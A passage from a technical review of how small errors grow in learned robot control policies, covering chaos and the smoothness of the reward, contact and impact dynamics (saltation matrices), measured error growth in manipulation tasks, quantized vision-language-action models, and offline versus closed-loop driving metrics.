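If λ is below −ln γ, these contributions shrink over time and add up to at most a constant times δ. The total reward is then Lipschitz continuous in the starting state. If λ is above −ln γ, the contributions grow until the drift reaches its maximum size. Taking that size as 1, this happens after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. The rewards from then on can differ completely, but discounting has reduced their weight to

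γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^α, with α = −ln γ/λ.

The total reward therefore changes by at most a constant times δ^α, which makes it Hölder continuous with exponent α. If α is 1, it is Lipschitz continuous, but if α is less than 1, it can be infinitely steep. Wang and colleagues use the performance difference lemma to prove the same result for changes in the policy's weights. When α is less than 1, the graph of total reward against the weights can be a fractal, jagged at every scale, and the gradient that many training algorithms try to follow may not exist.

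For γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01 per step. If λ is 0.1, α is about 0.1, so shrinking a weight change by a factor of ten billion reduces the bound on its effect only by a factor of ten. All seven original Dreamer V3 policies in the first table have exponents above the threshold. For the walker's walking task, α is about 0.06. *GIFT* brings the SAC exponents below the threshold on four of the five tasks in the second table, and the exponent for the walker's running task is just above it.

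The theorem limits how rough the surface can be, but it doesn't imply that a particular surface is rough. For example, if every state gives the same reward, the surface is flat however chaotic the motion. Wang and colleagues use an example system to show that the limit is exact in the worst case. Each step multiplies the state by a constant greater than 1 until its size reaches 1, and the cost at each step is the size of the state. With a factor of 1.1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is 0 when the state starts at 0, about 42 when it starts at 0.0001, and still about 16 when it starts 10,000 times closer to zero.

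Another experiment measured how the total cost changes when the policy weights move in tiny steps. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the cost curve became more jagged as γ increased, and at γ = 0.99 it had no usable slope. At γ = 0.9, the estimated α was 0.43 for the acrobot and close to 1 for an ordinary inverted pendulum. These policies had random weights, so the results show what an algorithm may face early in training.

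Wang and colleagues note that the gradient always exists for episodes of fixed length with smooth dynamics. However, it can be too large to be useful. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a derivative can grow to the order of 10³⁹ over 1,000 steps.

Training often succeeds anyway, partly because many algorithms add random noise to the actions. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that Gaussian noise smooths the objective in the same way that spreading heat evens out a material's temperature. The objective stays jagged if there is too little noise, but too much can erase a narrow peak that contains the best policy. They suggest that this is why policy gradient methods struggle with quadrotors.

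### Policies one update apart

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro et al., 2023) measured how much the reward varies around policies that an algorithm reaches in practice. The study took 600 policies from different stages of training with PPO, SAC and TD3. It made 1,000 slightly different versions of each policy by applying one training update with different batches of data, then ran each version for 1,000 steps. The policies and dynamics were deterministic.

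Policies with the same average reward could differ greatly in how much the reward varied after a single update. For some policies, up to about 10% of single updates cut the reward to less than half its most common value. The updated policies that failed usually collected reward at almost the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep. The walker then fell, which ended the episode, while the half-cheetah got stuck but sometimes recovered.

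These tests show that small action deviations can have almost no effect on reward for hundreds of steps and then reduce it sharply. A sudden fall doesn't prove that the motion is chaotic, though, because even in a non-chaotic system, a small error can make a robot fall if it is already close to losing its balance.

Rahn and colleagues reduced these failures by rejecting any update that made the worst nearby outcomes noticeably worse, which requires many test runs per update. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) avoids these runs by training PPO to predict the distribution of future rewards and penalizing distributions with frequent extreme values. The table shows the standard deviation of the reward after one update.

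| Robot | PPO | Rejecting updates | Penalizing extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Half-cheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty helped on three robots but made the half-cheetah less consistent. Jabs and colleagues suggest that ordinary PPO already works well there because its reward predictions track the variation in actual rewards more closely than on the other robots.

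### What bounded chaos costs

The exponent determines how quickly drift grows, but not how large it eventually becomes. If all the trajectories stay within a good gait, the states at a given step may differ while the average reward remains almost the same, as in the first section's example of Dreamer V3 balancing a pole.

Long-run averages can be predictable even when individual trajectories are not. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) illustrates this with the logistic map, s' = m·s·(1 − s). For chaotic values of m, two nearby starting points soon give unrelated sequences, but in the long run both sequences spend the same share of time in each part of the range. In the same paper, trained agents learned to steer a simulated swimmer to a goal through currents that remained chaotic.

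Their theorem about rewards provides weaker support. It shows that nearby states have similar distributions of total reward if γ·K_P is below 1, where K_P limits how much one step can increase the Wasserstein distance between distributions of states. They acknowledge that this condition fails for deterministic chaotic systems but expect noise to make K_P much smaller. Noise that is simply added to the next state doesn't reduce K_P, because it spreads out both distributions in the same way and leaves the distance between them unchanged.

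Chaos does become harmful when the gait comes close to a fall. Young and Pugeault found that unstable motion often made their SAC humanoids fall, and that the humanoids earned slightly more reward on average after fine-tuning. The average reward can be high despite such falls if they are rare.

Even when the walker doesn't fall, chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict its state. The original walking walker has a Lyapunov exponent of 0.161, so an error of 0.0001 in the measured state grows to 0.1 in about 43 steps. A sensor 1,000 times more accurate would extend the prediction by only another 43 steps. This limit matters if a person or another robot has to predict where the walker's leg will be.

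A positive Lyapunov exponent also rules out incremental stability, so certifying a bound on the action error at each step cannot guarantee that the drift stays proportional to that bound. However small the bound is, the drift can grow to the full width of the region in which the robot moves. A barrier function can still be used to prove that the robot never leaves a safe region, because it can allow trajectories to separate inside that region.

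## Contact and impact

Most of the growth bounds and stability conditions in earlier sections assume that a small change in the state or action causes at most a proportional change in the next state. That assumption fails when a robot touches, slips on or collides with something. A small error can then change when or whether contact happens, and cause drift far out of proportion to the error. But contact can also remove errors. For example, a box pushed against a wall ends up flush with it even if the push was slightly crooked.

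### How contact breaks smoothness

*Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2024) treats a robot with contacts as a hybrid dynamical system, which has several modes, such as airborne, sliding and sticking, each with its own smooth dynamics. The system changes mode when its state reaches a boundary, and the change can make the state jump. For example, when a foot lands, its velocity into the ground instantly drops to zero.

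An object's acceleration jumps when it starts to slip. Suppose a 1 kg block on a table stays still until the push on it exceeds 5 newtons, and friction drops to 4 newtons once the block slides. A push of 4.99 newtons doesn't move it, while a push of 5.01 newtons moves it about half a metre in one second. The distances would still differ by about half a metre if the two pushes were arbitrarily close to 5 newtons, one on each side, so no finite Lipschitz constant L_a bounds the change in state relative to the action error.

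In a collision, velocity jumps. For example, two balls might fall side by side, one of them 1 mm above the other, and each hit the floor at 1 m/s and rebound at half that speed. For the millisecond between the two landings, the lower ball moves up at 0.5 m/s while the upper one still moves down at 1 m/s, so their velocities differ by 1.5 m/s. A smaller height difference shortens this mismatch but doesn't reduce its size.

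The plain difference between two states is therefore a misleading measure of drift around an impact. In *Sensitivity analysis of hybrid systems with state jumps*, Saccon, van de Wouw and Nijmeijer (2014) extend the pre-impact part of the undisturbed trajectory forwards in time, past the impact, and the post-impact part backwards. They compare the disturbed system with the pre-impact part until it lands and with the post-impact part afterwards. A similar idea helps controllers that track a planned velocity, because otherwise their tracking error is large whenever the robot lands early or late. In *Robot control for simultaneous impact tasks via Quadratic Programming-based reference spreading* (2021), the controller switches to the post-impact plan only when it detects the impact.

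Real surfaces deform slightly on impact, so real collisions do have a Lipschitz constant, but it is very large. If a surface reverses a falling object's motion within a few milliseconds, the rate β in Grönwall's inequality is on the order of 1,000 per second. A bound that uses this rate throughout an episode allows errors to grow by a factor of e^1000 every second.

### The saltation matrix

The saltation matrix maps a small state error just before an impact to the error just after it, including the effect of landing early or late. Let c(s) be the distance to a fixed surface, R(s) the state just after an impact in state s, and F⁻ and F⁺ the rates of change of the state just before and just after the impact. c_s and R_s are the derivatives of c and R with respect to the state.

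Suppose the disturbed state differs from the undisturbed one by δ when the undisturbed system reaches the surface. The disturbed system then lands later by

t = −(c_s·δ)/(c_s·F⁻),

which is its remaining distance divided by its approach speed. It moves by F⁻·t before it lands, so the impact takes it to about R(s) + R_s·(δ + F⁻·t). Meanwhile, the undisturbed system moves on to R(s) + F⁺·t. Subtracting the two and inserting t gives a new difference of Ξ·δ, where

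Ξ = R_s + (F⁺ − R_s·F⁻)·c_s/(c_s·F⁻)

is the saltation matrix. The first term gives the effect of the impact if both systems landed at the same moment, and the second adds the effect of the timing. Kong and colleagues show that the formula is the same if the disturbed system lands early.

For the ball, the state consists of height and upward velocity. If it hits the floor at speed u and rebounds at half that speed (a coefficient of restitution of 0.5), the saltation matrix has the rows

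(−0.5, 0) and (1.5·g/u, −0.5),

where g is 9.81 m/s². The bounce halves an existing height or velocity error and reverses its sign. It also turns a height error into a velocity error, through the entry 1.5·g/u. At an impact speed of 1 m/s, a height error of 1 mm becomes a velocity error of about 0.015 m/s. At 0.1 m/s, the same height error becomes about 0.15 m/s.

The slower impact is worse because gravity has longer to act between the two landings. At 1 m/s, the higher ball lands about 1 ms after the lower one. In that time, the higher ball gains 0.01 m/s, half of which remains after its bounce, and the lower ball loses 0.01 m/s on its way up, so their velocities end up differing by 0.015 m/s. At 0.1 m/s, the delay is about ten times longer.

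### Grazing contact

The entry 1.5·g/u grows without limit as the impact speed approaches zero, but the actual velocity error stays bounded. The saltation matrix is a linear estimate that assumes the ball keeps its approach speed over the last millimetre. At 0.1 m/s, gravity speeds the higher ball up noticeably over that distance, so the exact velocity error is about 0.11 m/s instead of 0.15.

The estimate fails at grazing contact, where the system only just touches the surface. Suppose someone throws the ball straight up so that it just reaches the ceiling. A second ball, launched from 1 mm higher at the same speed, hits the ceiling at 0.14 m/s and bounces back at half that speed, so the two balls' velocities then differ by 0.21 m/s. If the second ball starts only 0.01 mm higher, the difference is still 0.021 m/s. Making the error a hundred times smaller reduces its effect only tenfold,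 because the effect grows with the square root of the error. A ball launched from 1 mm lower misses the ceiling, and its velocity stays the same as the first ball's.

Arne Nordmark found this square root in a model of a vibrating machine part that sometimes hits a stop. *Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems* (2015) describes his map from one vibration to the next. The map is linear if the part misses the stop, but contains a square-root term if the part hits it. This term stretches small differences by a factor that grows without limit as the impact becomes gentler.

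Repeated grazing sometimes makes motion chaotic. In *Grazing bifurcations of linear impact oscillators in the zero damping limit*, Goodman and Simpson (2026) simulated a block on a spring, with a periodic force driving the block so that it just touches a wall. For most of the resonant frequencies they examined, driving the block slightly below resonance gave stable, repeating motion, while driving it slightly above appeared to give chaos.

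The saltation matrix also applies only when both systems make the same contacts in the same order. If a walking robot's two feet land almost together, a small error can change which foot lands first. For this case, Kong and colleagues point to the Bouligand derivative, which in effect combines saltation matrices for the different orders.

### Contact that removes errors

If an object hits a surface without bouncing, some errors disappear. On a frictionless slope, Kong and colleagues' matrix sets position and velocity errors perpendicular to the surface to zero and leaves errors along the surface unchanged. If the object sticks where it lands, all velocity errors disappear. Position errors along its direction of flight also disappear, because an object slightly ahead or behind on the same path lands in the same place.

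The same impact can amplify other errors. If an object approaches a flat floor at an angle of 1 degree and sticks where it lands, a 1 mm height error moves the landing point by 57 mm. Leaving a surface does not amplify errors this way in the linear estimate, because the contact force falls smoothly to zero and the saltation matrix is the identity.

Contraction theory extends to systems with impacts. Nearby trajectories converge if both the motion between impacts and every saltation matrix shrink distances.

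Robots can use contact to reduce errors. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (2017) credits Matthew Mason with the idea of pushing as a mechanical funnel, which narrows an object's possible positions without sensors. *Robust Pushing* (2024) gives the example of pushing a flat-sided object with contact along a whole edge, a method that Kevin Lynch and Mason published in 1995.

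A robot can also use contact to work out where it is. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) compares planners for a seven-joint arm as its movements become less accurate. At the highest level of uncertainty, only planners that could choose the next move based on which contacts occurred found even a partial solution within 50 minutes.

### Injecting action errors into manipulation tasks

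Contact makes it hard to predict from equations whether a robot arm's errors will grow. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured error growth in twelve simulated tasks, including lifting a cube, hanging up a tool and opening a drawer. At each tested state, Goyal added random noise to the part of one action that moves the gripper through space. The noise was about as large as a trained policy's prediction error on demonstrations held back from training. Two tasks had no trained policy, so Goyal used the noise level from a policy for another task.

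In the open-loop test, the robot then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, which covered the ten tasks that had a trained policy, the policy chose a new action at every step. The perturbed and unperturbed runs used the same random numbers, so the policy's randomness didn't cause any difference between them.

For each state, Goyal fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the drift over K steps, averaging over eight perturbed runs. The slope λ resembles a Lyapunov exponent, but it describes only a short window. A state gets a definite label if λ passes two tests:

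- Its size is at least ln 2/K, the rate that doubles or halves the drift over the window. For 24 steps, this is 0.0289.
- Its size is at least 2.365 times its standard error, so that its sign is reasonably certain.

A state that passes both tests is unstable if λ is positive and stable if λ is negative. All other states are unresolved. The table shows the open-loop results for states from demonstrations, with shares in percent.

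| Task | Median λ, 24 steps | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.015 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Can | 0.009 | 2.9 | 15.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 |
| Square | 0.017 | 1.5 | 27.9 | 1.5 | 62.4 |
| Tool Hang | 0.026 | 1.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 65.6 |
| Coffee | 0.007 | 5.5 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 42.0 |
| Nut assembly | 0.009 | 4.7 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 40.1 |
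| Square, generated demonstrations | 0.020 | 1.6 | 29.8 | 1.4 | 63.7 |
| Stack | 0.019 | 0.3 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 74.5 |
| Open cabinet | 0.016 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 74.4 |
| Open drawer | 0.018 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 77.3 |
| Counter to cabinet | 0.020 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 84.7 |
| Turn on tap | 0.023 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 84.5 |

Over 24 steps, most states were unresolved, usually because the fitted rate was too small. This was the case for 78% of the states in the lifting task. Noisy measurements were rarely the cause, since at least 90% of the states that passed the first test also passed the second. The median rates correspond to the drift growing by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9 over the window, so a typical error grew slowly and rarely died out.

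### Early growth and a later plateau

In the lifting task, shortening the window from 24 steps to 8 raised the unstable share from 21.1% to 69.7%, although Goyal used the same states and runs. In the cabinet task, the share rose from 3.2% to 74.4%. The drift usually grows quickly in the first few steps and then levels off, so a longer window averages the early growth with the plateau.

Suppose the drift grows at a rate of 0.09 for eight steps, roughly doubling, and then stays constant. The rate fitted over eight steps is 0.09, which exceeds the threshold of 0.087 for that window, so the state counts as unstable. The rate fitted over 24 steps is only about 0.02, and the state counts as unresolved, even though the drift is still about twice its original size. An unresolved state can therefore be one where the error grew early and never shrank.

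Goyal attributes the plateau to the geometry of the task, which limits how far the two runs can separate. The robot's motors may explain part of the early growth. An arm needs time to carry out a wrong command, so its position error can increase for several steps even if nothing amplifies it. Replaying relative commands then does not correct that error, which would also produce a plateau.

The action-chunk theorem in the imitation learning section allows errors to grow at first, but requires them to shrink afterwards at a guaranteed rate. Goyal rarely observed such shrinking within 24 steps. Errors could still begin to shrink slowly later, but the theorem would then require very long chunks.

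### Replanning rarely shrinks the error

Replanning gives the policy a chance to correct the error, but the drift seldom clearly shrank. In the closed-loop test, each task had between 3 and 88 stable states and hundreds that were not stable. When the policy replanned, states that were unstable in the open-loop test usually stayed unstable or became unresolved, and almost none became stable.

The move from unstable to unresolved is weaker evidence that replanning helps than it seems. In six of the ten tasks, the policy planned only 8 actions at a time, so Goyal measured the open-loop rate over 8 steps but the closed-loop rate over 24. The longer window alone moves many states from unstable to unresolved. It doesn't explain the scarcity of stable states, since the threshold for a stable label is lower over 24 steps than over 8.

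All the policies in Goyal's tests learned by imitation, mostly from successful demonstrations that contain few corrections. Policies trained by reinforcement learning practise recovering from their own mistakes and might do better, although they can also amplify small displacements, as the walking policies in the previous section did. Goyal's tests ran only in simulation and injected one error per run, so they don't show how errors add up in a real policy, which makes a new error at every step.

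Error growth does not necessarily make the robot fail. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to a policy's actions on three of the same tasks. Success on Can and Square began to fall at fairly small errors, while success on Lift held up under much larger ones. But Lift had no stable states in Goyal's demonstrations, and errors grew in most of its states over eight steps. A gripper can probably pick up a cube from many slightly different positions, which could explain why larger errors did less harm on Lift.

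### Failures at contact boundaries

Goyal didn't separate states with contact from states without it, so the evidence that contact causes the growth is indirect. Among the four tasks from the robomimic benchmark, Tool Hang, which requires precise insertion, had the highest median rate in demonstrations. But in states the policies reached themselves, the four medians were almost equal, between 0.018 and 0.021.

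Goyal also trained a network to predict the open-loop label from camera images and the robot's joint and gripper readings. Given one unstable and one stable state, the network ranked them correctly 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task and the source of the states. Some of what determines error growth is therefore visible in the scene, though it may not be contact.

Zhou (2026), in *Boundary Fragility in Chunked Robot Manipulation and Post-Training*, measured the effect of contact more directly. In simulation, a gripper picks up a bowl by its curved wall, whose steepness depends on where the fingers land. Friction holds the bowl only if the tangent of the local wall angle, as Zhou defines it, is below the friction coefficient. Beyond this boundary, squeezing harder pushes the bowl out of the gripper. Across 576 trials with different curvatures and friction levels, the bowl began to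 slip an average of 0.46 mm from the predicted boundary.

For the bowl in the main test, this boundary lay 52.3 mm from the centre. Delays in the policy's computation made the arm overshoot, and its median first contact was 70.4 mm from the centre. Damping the delayed commands brought the median to 51.8 mm, just inside the boundary, and raised the success rate from 41.4% to 90.6%. A shift in the contact point of the same size that didn't cross the boundary would probably have mattered much less.

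Zhou concludes that errors shrink during free motion and that failures concentrate at contact. The first claim is based on a linear model of the arm's tracking error, in which errors shrink by about 4% per step with a delay of 100 ms but do not shrink with a delay of 200 ms. The 100 ms result corresponds to a rate of −0.042, which would count as stable under Goyal's rule, yet Goyal found few stable states. The two studies used different tasks and policies, and Zhou's model describes how the arm follows commands, not how a learned policy reacts to a displaced state.

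Position drift can also be an incomplete measure of an error during contact, because the main effect may be a large force. In another of Zhou's tests, a robot pushed drawers and cabinet doors shut. When it kept pushing towards its target after they closed, the peak force averaged 452.9 newtons. Moving the target back by 4 mm when they closed reduced this to 187.4 newtons without lowering the success rate.

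The same action error also matters more during contact because the correct movements are smaller. According to *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026), the position changes that vision-language-action models have to command shrink almost to zero during contact, where the robot needs corrections of less than a millimetre. An error that is small compared with a reaching movement can be larger than the whole correction. Contact also hides the misalignment from the camera.

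Controlling force as well as position can make a robot less sensitive to such errors. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) tests policies that are given a position for an 8 mm wide hole that is off by up to 7.5 mm. Every type of policy did worse as the error increased, but policies that controlled only the gripper's pose declined most. They searched for the hole with jerky movements that repeatedly made and broke contact, and their breakage rate was more than twice that of policies that also controlled force.

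## Per-step accuracy compared with task success

Developers often check whether a changed policy still works by comparing its actions with recorded ones, which is much quicker than letting the policy act. This check is unreliable for robot policies with rounded weights. Their action errors can differ about twentyfold with no visible effect on success, and policies with similar errors can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar scenes. However, policies with the largest errors do tend to fail more often. In driving, the distance between the planned and recorded paths is a poor predictor of how well a system drives. A score based on the plan's collisions and progress has been a much better predictor, but in a comparison of only eight systems.

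### Rounded robot policies

In *LoopQ*, Syed Umer Bukhari, Magnus Almgren and Ahmed Ali-Eldin compared ways of rounding the weights of vision-language-action models. They tested the models on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, instructions, starting pose and other features of those tasks.

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. GPTQ and AWQ use recorded frames to reduce the effect of rounding on the network's outputs. ActQuant and QuantVLA are designed for robot policies. *ActQuant* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) gives more bits to the weight matrices that matter most for the actions.

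The table gives results for two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The action error is the average difference between the rounded and original policies' action chunks on the same recorded frames, as a percentage of the original chunk's size. The last two columns give the change in success rate from the original policy, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Bits per weight | Action error | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus |
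|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nearest value | 8 | 0.2% | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| π0.5, GPTQ | 4 | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| π0.5, nearest value | 4 | 2.5% | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5, AWQ | 4 | 3.6% | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| π0.5, ActQuant | 4 | 3.3% | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5, ActQuant | 3 | 8.8% | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| GR00T N1.5, GPTQ | 4 | 0.5% | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| GR00T N1.5, nearest value | 4 | 1.6% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, AWQ | 4 | 1.7% | −0.3 | +0.2 |
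| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | 4 | 15% | −0.2 | −4.2 |

In the first four rows, the error varies almost twentyfold, but no policy loses a measurable amount of success. With about 2,000 episodes per test, Bukhari and colleagues could detect only losses of roughly two points or more, so smaller ones may exist. AWQ and 4-bit ActQuant have similar errors, but only ActQuant does worse on LIBERO-plus, and its loss of 2.3 points is close to the smallest they could detect.

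Bukhari and colleagues conclude that offline action error does not predict success. Their data support this for errors below about 4%, but for each model, the version with the largest error also has the largest loss on LIBERO-plus. Across the six versions of π0.5, the rank correlation between error and loss is about 0.71, though six versions are too few to rule out chance.

The effect of an error also depends on how difficult the task is. On the mildest LIBERO-plus changes, QuantVLA succeeded slightly more often than the original GR00T N1.5 (88.8% against 87.0% of episodes). On the most severe changes, it succeeded less often (43.8% against 56.2%). Bukhari and colleagues suggest that an error can be harmless when the policy is confident but can change the policy's decision when the policy is unsure.

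They measured the errors on very few frames, 6 for GR00T N1.5 and 16 in one of the comparisons for π0.5, so a single unusual frame can dominate the mean error. In that π0.5 comparison, rounding to the nearest 4-bit value had a mean error of 12% but a median of 2%.

An average over a few frames can also miss a rare failure. On one frame, AWQ pushed a value inside π0.5 past the largest number the 16-bit format can hold. With one way of running the network, this crashed the server, and the 68 episodes that could not run counted as failures. The success rate on that group of tasks fell to 84.4%, although AWQ succeeded in 97.7% of the episodes that ran.

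Bukhari and colleagues also ran identical model files on three types of processor. The outcomes agreed in 90% to 99% of episodes, and success rates stayed similar. Tiny differences in arithmetic can probably change the result of an individual episode, then, without much effect on the success rate.

### Calibrating on the states a policy visits

Chen and colleagues, whose own, unrelated method is named LoopQ, studied 2-bit policies that drift into states missing from the demonstrations. They ran a 2-bit policy for 256 episodes and took one state from each. They added these states, along with relit and cropped versions of the recorded images, to the calibration data, which determine the input directions that receive the rounding error. They then rounded the original weights again.

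In the GR00T N1.7 model, this change reduced the output error on visited states in 427 of 432 layers. The error on demonstrations rose slightly. In the part of the network that produces the actions, the error on visited states fell by 4.6% for each 1% increase in error on demonstrations. A developer who judged the layers only by their accuracy on demonstrations would have rejected the change.

Adding both the visited states and the relit and cropped images raised success on LIBERO-plus from 55.9% to 57.5%, compared with 61.8% for the original policy. Adding only the visited states lowered success to 54.8%, and adding only the images lowered it to 55.4%. Each addition alone made the policy more robust to camera changes but less robust to new starting poses, while the combination avoided this trade-off. All these differences are small for a test with 1,000 task instances, even though Chen and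 colleagues averaged over three runs.

They then fine-tuned the 2-bit policy so that the information reaching its action network matched the original more closely, which raised success to 60.4%. Across the three versions, the error in the final actions on held-out recordings fell from 0.0057 to 0.0052 to 0.0046. Here lower offline error did go with higher success, even though the second version had larger errors inside its layers on demonstrations.

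Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm, with 25 trials of each of three tasks.

| Policy | Stack a cup | Lemon into a lidded bin | Cube and apple into a box | Total of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 21 | 13 | 59 |
| 2 bits, Chen and colleagues | 25 | 21 | 12 | 58 |

With 75 trials per policy, the 95% margin on the difference in success rates is about ±13 percentage points, so the 2-bit policy could still be noticeably worse. That policy had also received the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of visited states.

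Two other 2-bit methods, QTIP and QuIP#, were calibrated only on demonstrations and succeeded in 49 and 31 trials, respectively. In simulation on the standard LIBERO tasks, QuIP# had scored 96.3%, compared with 96.4% for the original π0.5. Even a closed-loop test can therefore fail to reveal a serious weakness if the tasks are too easy.

### Errors along the policy's own path

To measure action deviation, Akbari and colleagues ran a rounded π0.5 on 50 episodes and computed the action the original policy would take in every state the rounded one reached. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference for two policies with about 2.5 bits per weight.

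| Decisions in the episode | ActQuant | Nearest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| 11th to 20th | 0.102 | 0.147 |
| 31st onwards | 0.116 | 0.131 |

At the start of the episode, the errors of ActQuant and rounding to the nearest value differed by only 13%, but ActQuant completed 38 episodes and rounding completed 6. By the middle of the episode, the gap in error had widened to 44%. Each comparison uses the same state for both actions, so the displaced state doesn't directly add to these figures. The rounded policy makes larger errors in the states it reaches later.

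Drift into unfamiliar states could explain this, but the later stages of a task may be more sensitive to rounding even without drift. Most of the weaker policy's episodes had already failed by the end, so the last row covers only the few that were still running, and the narrower gap there doesn't mean that the policy recovered.

In another comparison, Akbari and colleagues changed only how they divided the available bits among the weight matrices. Their method had a mean squared action error of 0.0088 on held-out recordings, compared with 0.0127 for a standard rule. It succeeded in 86.0% of episodes, compared with 83.1% for the standard rule. With 800 episodes each, this 2.9-point difference could still be due to chance. When they repeated their method with different calibration episodes, its success rate varied between 85.7% and 88.9%.

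### The same offset at different moments

Rounding changes many actions at once, which makes it hard to tell which errors matter. In *DyQ-VLA*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead added a single offset to a robot policy's action. The policy recovered when they added the offset at one step but failed when they added the same offset at another. Changing only the offset's direction also changed the outcome. These are individual examples without success rates, so they show that direction and timing can matter but not how often. Goyal's tests with random noise measured growth in many more states, and the adversarial attacks in an earlier section show how much damage errors in well-chosen directions can do.

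Zheng and colleagues also tested whether it matters when a policy switches between four levels of precision during an episode. Their method uses higher precision at steps where the policy reacts strongly to an existing error. Shuffling the order of the levels lowered success on LIBERO from 97.8% to 96.7%. The gripper's average distance from the demonstrated path rose from 55 to 66 mm.

Direction also determines whether errors accumulate. In Zheng and colleagues' measurements, errors in the gripper's position varied widely around a fairly stable average, while errors in its rotation gradually built up in one direction. To track the rotation error, they added up the estimated effect of rounding at each step. Keeping the direction of each effect let the sum follow the error both up and down, whereas a sum of the sizes alone could not fall when new errors cancelled old ones.

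Success rates can also hide drift that the policy later corrects. The table compares versions of π0.5 on LIBERO. Its step counts and distances from the demonstrated path are averages over successful episodes only.

| Version | Success | Steps | Distance from demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 159.7 | 60 mm |
| ActQuant | 96.5% | 191.2 | 72 mm |
| QuantVLA | 97.7% | 186.4 | 70 mm |
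| DyQ-VLA | 97.8% | 149.5 | 55 mm |

ActQuant and QuantVLA succeeded about as often as the original but took 17% to 20% more steps, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to corrections. Their comparison has a weakness, however, because they report success rates of only 16.0% for GPTQ and 11.5% for AWQ at 4 bits, while Bukhari and colleagues measured about 97% for both on the same benchmark. Differences in which layers the two groups rounded might explain part of this gap, but Zheng and colleagues' versions of GPTQ and AWQ may also have been faulty.

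### Offline scores in driving

Researchers in automated driving have long scored planners offline by measuring how far the planned path lies from the path a human driver took in the same recorded scene. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings that count against this measure. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the distance and driving quality in simulation, and the planner with the best offline score in a competition that year drove poorly. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best offline scores using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic.

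Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with published results for seven systems. A useful error measure should have a rank correlation close to −1 with driving score. They report −0.36 for path error, but the figures in their table give only about −0.14. Without the weakest system, the correlation becomes +0.37, so larger errors go with slightly better driving.

They then tested the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that also uses recorded scenes but checks the consequences of a four-second plan. The score for a plan is

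N·D·(5·T + 2·C + 5·P)/12.

N falls if the car causes a collision, and D falls if it leaves the drivable area. T measures the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and P measures progress along the route. A path half a metre from the human driver's can score well if it stays on an empty road, but badly if it hits a parked car.

Wang and colleagues measured driving performance with Bench2Drive, in which the system drives 220 short routes in a simulator and other road users react to it. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

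| System | NAVSIM score | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the offline NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest systems, which are in the same order on both scores. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.6, so the NAVSIM score is less reliable for choosing between good systems.

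The eight systems are also not a random sample, because Wang and colleagues started from 15 methods with published results and kept those with both scores and consistent configurations. Three of the eight, Hydra-MDP, Hydra-NeXt and DriveSuprim, share authors. The systems also differ in their networks, sensors and training data, so a better network could raise both scores even if the offline score measured nothing specific to closed-loop driving. Repeated runs of one system can differ by about 5 points in driving score, not much less than the 7-point gap between SafeDrive and Hydra-NeXt.

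Progress alone has a correlation of 0.83. Avoiding collisions has a correlation of 0.45, and all eight systems score above 97% on it. Multiplying N, D and P gives a correlation of 0.90 again, as does adding D and P. Eight systems are too few to determine which formula is best.

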